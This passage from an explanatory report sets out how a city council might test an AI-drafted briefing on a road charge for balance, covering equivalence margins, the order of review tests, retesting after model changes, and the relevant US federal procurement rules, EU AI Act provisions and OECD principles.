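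The model wrote the stronger case badly, so the draft passes if the council compares its gap with zero but clearly fails if the council compares it with the human texts' gap. If the council wants each side to have its best case, it should base its decision on the comparison with human writing.

Weinberg proposes a human benchmark for the related task of summarising public submissions. An AI tool could be used in public deliberation only if independent tests showed that it preserves dissenting and rare contributions about as often as human summarisers do. This benchmark is weak if the human summaries are poor. It can also drift if each year's approved AI briefing becomes the comparison for the next, since five allowances of 0.3 points in the same direction add up to 1.5 points.

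The most meaningful margin would be the smallest strength gap that changes the group's final opinion. Suppose a trial found that each extra point of strength gap moved support for the charge by 5 percentage points. If the council expected residents to split 54 to 46, a shift of 4 percentage points would produce a tie, so the margin would be 0.8 points. For an expected split of 51 to 49, the margin would be 0.2 points, and the test would need about 1,340 readers. For a split of 70 to 30, the margin would be 4 points, and almost any briefing would pass. That would be too lenient, because the council may also care about the size of the majority, and the 30% in the minority are entitled to a fair briefing even if they would lose anyway.

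The 5-point figure would also be hard to establish. If the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 10, the margin for a 4-point shift could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2. Test readers don't discuss the briefing or question experts, so their opinions may not move as the group's would. The organiser could give each half of the 200 residents a different version, but the 95% range for the difference in final support would still be about ±14 points, and one half would have deliberated with a worse briefing.

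A reasonable compromise is for the council to set a fixed margin, justify it with a rough estimate of the effect on opinion, and add a comparison with human-written cases where someone has supplied them. The supporters and opponents who review the briefing can agree on the margin, but they have to do so before anyone sees the ratings. Otherwise, a council that knew its interval was −0.46 to −0.04 would be tempted to choose a margin of 0.5 so that the briefing passed.

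### The order of the tests

The ratings are only one of several tests, because a small strength gap can't make up for a false figure or a missing argument. The tests most likely to change the text should come first, mainly because the ratings apply only to the version people read. If reviewers rewrite an argument after 600 people have rated it, the council has paid for ratings of an outdated version.

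| Test, in order | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check | False or outdated claims, invented sources, figures that don't measure what the text implies | A slanted choice of true facts |
| Coverage | Missing arguments and options that residents have already raised | Anything absent from the list, and arguments that are present but feeble |
| Partisan review | Weak versions of a side's own case, loaded words, selective background facts | Gaps that neither side knows about |
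| Ratings by both sides | Unequal strength or approval among ordinary readers | Missing arguments, and errors that both sides believe |
| Small randomised trial | Effects of order or wording that readers don't notice | Small effects, and whether a change of opinion is due to slant or to learning |

The fact check needs a short second round after the partisan review, because reviewers will have added figures. A percentage is a poor pass mark for coverage, because the one consideration in twenty that the draft omits might be the care workers. The council could instead require a written reason for each listed consideration that the draft leaves out. "The shopkeepers' point about parking is part of argument 2" is a good reason. "No space" is sometimes a good reason too, but residents should be able to see it.

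In the trial, some readers would get the draft as it stands, and others would get a version with the two columns swapped or one without the strongest argument against the charge. With 200 readers per version, the council would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 points in the strength gap, so a trial of this size can reliably detect only large effects. If order matters, the council can easily fix the problem by printing half of the copies each way.

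A briefing should have to pass every test, because doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. But this means that a fair draft can easily fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. The council can raise the odds by recruiting more readers. With about 750 readers instead of 595, a briefing has a 90% chance of passing the 0.3 margin when the true gap is zero. The council should also leave time for at least one revision.

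### When two tests disagree

The council should usually rely on the test that can detect the fault in question. For example, if opponents mark the briefing down over its sentence that traffic fell by 11% in New York, but the fact-checker has confirmed the figure, the council should keep the sentence and note who measured the fall and over what period.

If a draft includes every consideration on the council's list, but a reviewer who works as a carer names one that is missing, the council should add it to both the list and the briefing, even though the draft's coverage score was high.

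Reviewers and ordinary readers can also disagree. Suppose all three opponents on the review panel approve of the draft, but only 45% of the opponents among the test readers do. The three may not be typical of opponents, or they may have grown attached to a text they helped to write. The readers' comments are the best guide to what to do. If many of them object to the same sentence, the council should change it. If they object to seeing any case for the charge, no fair briefing would satisfy them, and the council should publish the low rating with an explanation.

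The hardest case to decide is when a briefing gets good ratings but does badly in a trial. If opponents approve just as much of the copy that leaves out their strongest argument, the council has to rely on coverage and partisan review to judge whether the column is complete. If reading the briefing raises support for the charge by six points but every other test went well, the council shouldn't fail it for that alone. Someone should still reread the background section and look for the fact that caused the increase.

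### What to test again after a change

If the supplier replaces the model after the council has approved a briefing, that briefing remains as fair as it was. But audits of the old model may not apply to the new one, so the council can no longer rely on them to judge the next draft. If a chatbot answers residents' questions about the briefing, its answers can change with the new model, so the council should put its test questions to the chatbot again before residents use it.

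| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Spelling or layout | A proofread, with a check that neither column has become more prominent |
| A figure or its source | The fact check for that passage, then approval by reviewers from both sides |
| An argument added, cut or rewritten | All five tests, with new readers for the ratings |
| The model or the prompt, for a new draft | All five tests on the draft, and paired-prompt tests on the system |
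| A translation, summary or video script | The fact check and partisan review in the new form, then a smaller round of ratings |
| Events, such as new traffic data | The fact check, shortly before printing |

The council needs to know when the model has changed so that it can repeat its system tests. The contract clause in the US Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires suppliers to give written notice before any material change likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. Suppliers must also verify every year that the system still complies, and test it for bias with methods that include paired prompts where feasible.

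The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has a weaker rule. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a supplier has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias. The rule works only if the supplier notices the increase and admits it. A council would do better to copy the Energy Department's wording, and it should also record the exact model version and prompt used for each draft.

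Retesting a briefing raises the chance that it passes by luck. A briefing whose true gap equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing one equivalence test. If the council makes only cosmetic changes and tests it five times with new readers, the chance that it passes at least once is about 23%. The council should report every attempt, including the failures, and retest only after a change that someone can defend as an improvement.

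### What American federal rules require

Someone still has to decide what counts as balanced enough. Governments have begun to write rules on neutral AI, but these mostly concern the companies that supply the models. In the United States, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of 23 July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

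The order contains no test or threshold, and it directs officials to avoid being too prescriptive. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or its evaluation results. The order is a poor fit for briefings because it emphasizes intention. A model doesn't break the rule if it accidentally gives opponents of a road charge four weak arguments, or if it follows a slanted prompt. Critics could also object that the order's only example of a dogma comes from one side of American politics.

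The detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), came out in December 2025. It requires agencies to ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report bad answers, and a summary document about the model, system or data. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, but don't have to. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

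Agencies have since adopted different rules. The Energy Department's clause prohibits a system from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Of these rules, it is the closest to an ordinary idea of balance. The GSA's clause, in force since 19 October 2026, moves away from that idea. According to Will, the GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and now requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually, though the government may run its own automated checks for bias. The clause applies where a language model handles government data and is a material feature of what the government is buying, according to a law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later, the Pentagon told its buyers that following the two principles is mandatory and gave them template wording to adapt (Harper,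 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

None of this binds a city council, even an American one, because the order covers only federal purchases. A council may still benefit, since suppliers that have prepared bias evaluations for federal agencies can easily share them. Those evaluations would describe the model's behavior on national politics, not the balance of the two-page briefing on an €8 charge.

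### What the EU AI Act requires

The city charges in euros, so I assume it is in the European Union. According to the European Commission, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must say that AI generated it, unless the text has had proper human review.

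Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a local issue counts as a matter of public interest, and "published" means available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers. A briefing sent privately to 200 named residents might therefore not be covered by this rule. The rule applies once the council puts the briefing on its website, which it should do anyway.

The exception applies only if people with relevant knowledge review the substance of the text, and the review must include a fact check. A person or organisation must also take legal responsibility for publication, with contact details that readers can easily find. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text isn't enough. The five tests would comfortably meet the review requirement. But if an official then asks a model to shorten the approved briefing, and the model changes the substance,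 the exception doesn't apply again until someone has reviewed the new version.

Because the rule concerns honesty about authorship rather than balance, a factually correct briefing that argued only for the charge could qualify for the exception and carry no label. The council should disclose its use of AI even where the law does not require it.

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which must undergo a risk assessment before they can enter the EU market (European Partnership for Democracy, 2026). The European Commission's *Recital 62* counts systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, as high-risk. A mini-public that advises a council is neither an election nor a referendum. If the same briefing went to every voter before a referendum on the charge, the system's classification would depend on whether the council intended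 it to influence the vote or only to inform voters.

In examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, an app that matches voters with parties is high-risk, but a neutral chatbot that tells people on behalf of election authorities when and where to vote is not. A document that sets out arguments on both sides falls between the two, though its purpose is closer to the chatbot's. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published its fuller guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026 as a non-binding draft with no timetable for adoption.

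There is time to settle the matter because an amending regulation has postponed the high-risk rules. Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the rules will apply to this category from 2 December 2027.

### The OECD's guidance

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends in its 2020 good practice principles for deliberation that participants have access to a wide range of accurate, relevant and accessible evidence and expertise. Weinberg considers the OECD's system for evaluating deliberative processes the most developed in the field, and names the OECD among the bodies that could write standards for AI tools.

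The principles are voluntary. "A wide range" requires coverage and "accurate" requires a fact check, but the principles don't require the two sides' arguments to be equally strong or set a limit on how unequal they may be. The council therefore has to set that limit itself and justify it to both sides.

Under the OECD's principles, participants should also be able to question speakers, including experts and advocates they have chosen themselves. No test of a document can give them that opportunity. If a resident at the city's deliberative poll wonders who drives across the boundary most often, she can ask to hear from a care worker, even if all five tests missed that gap in the briefing.
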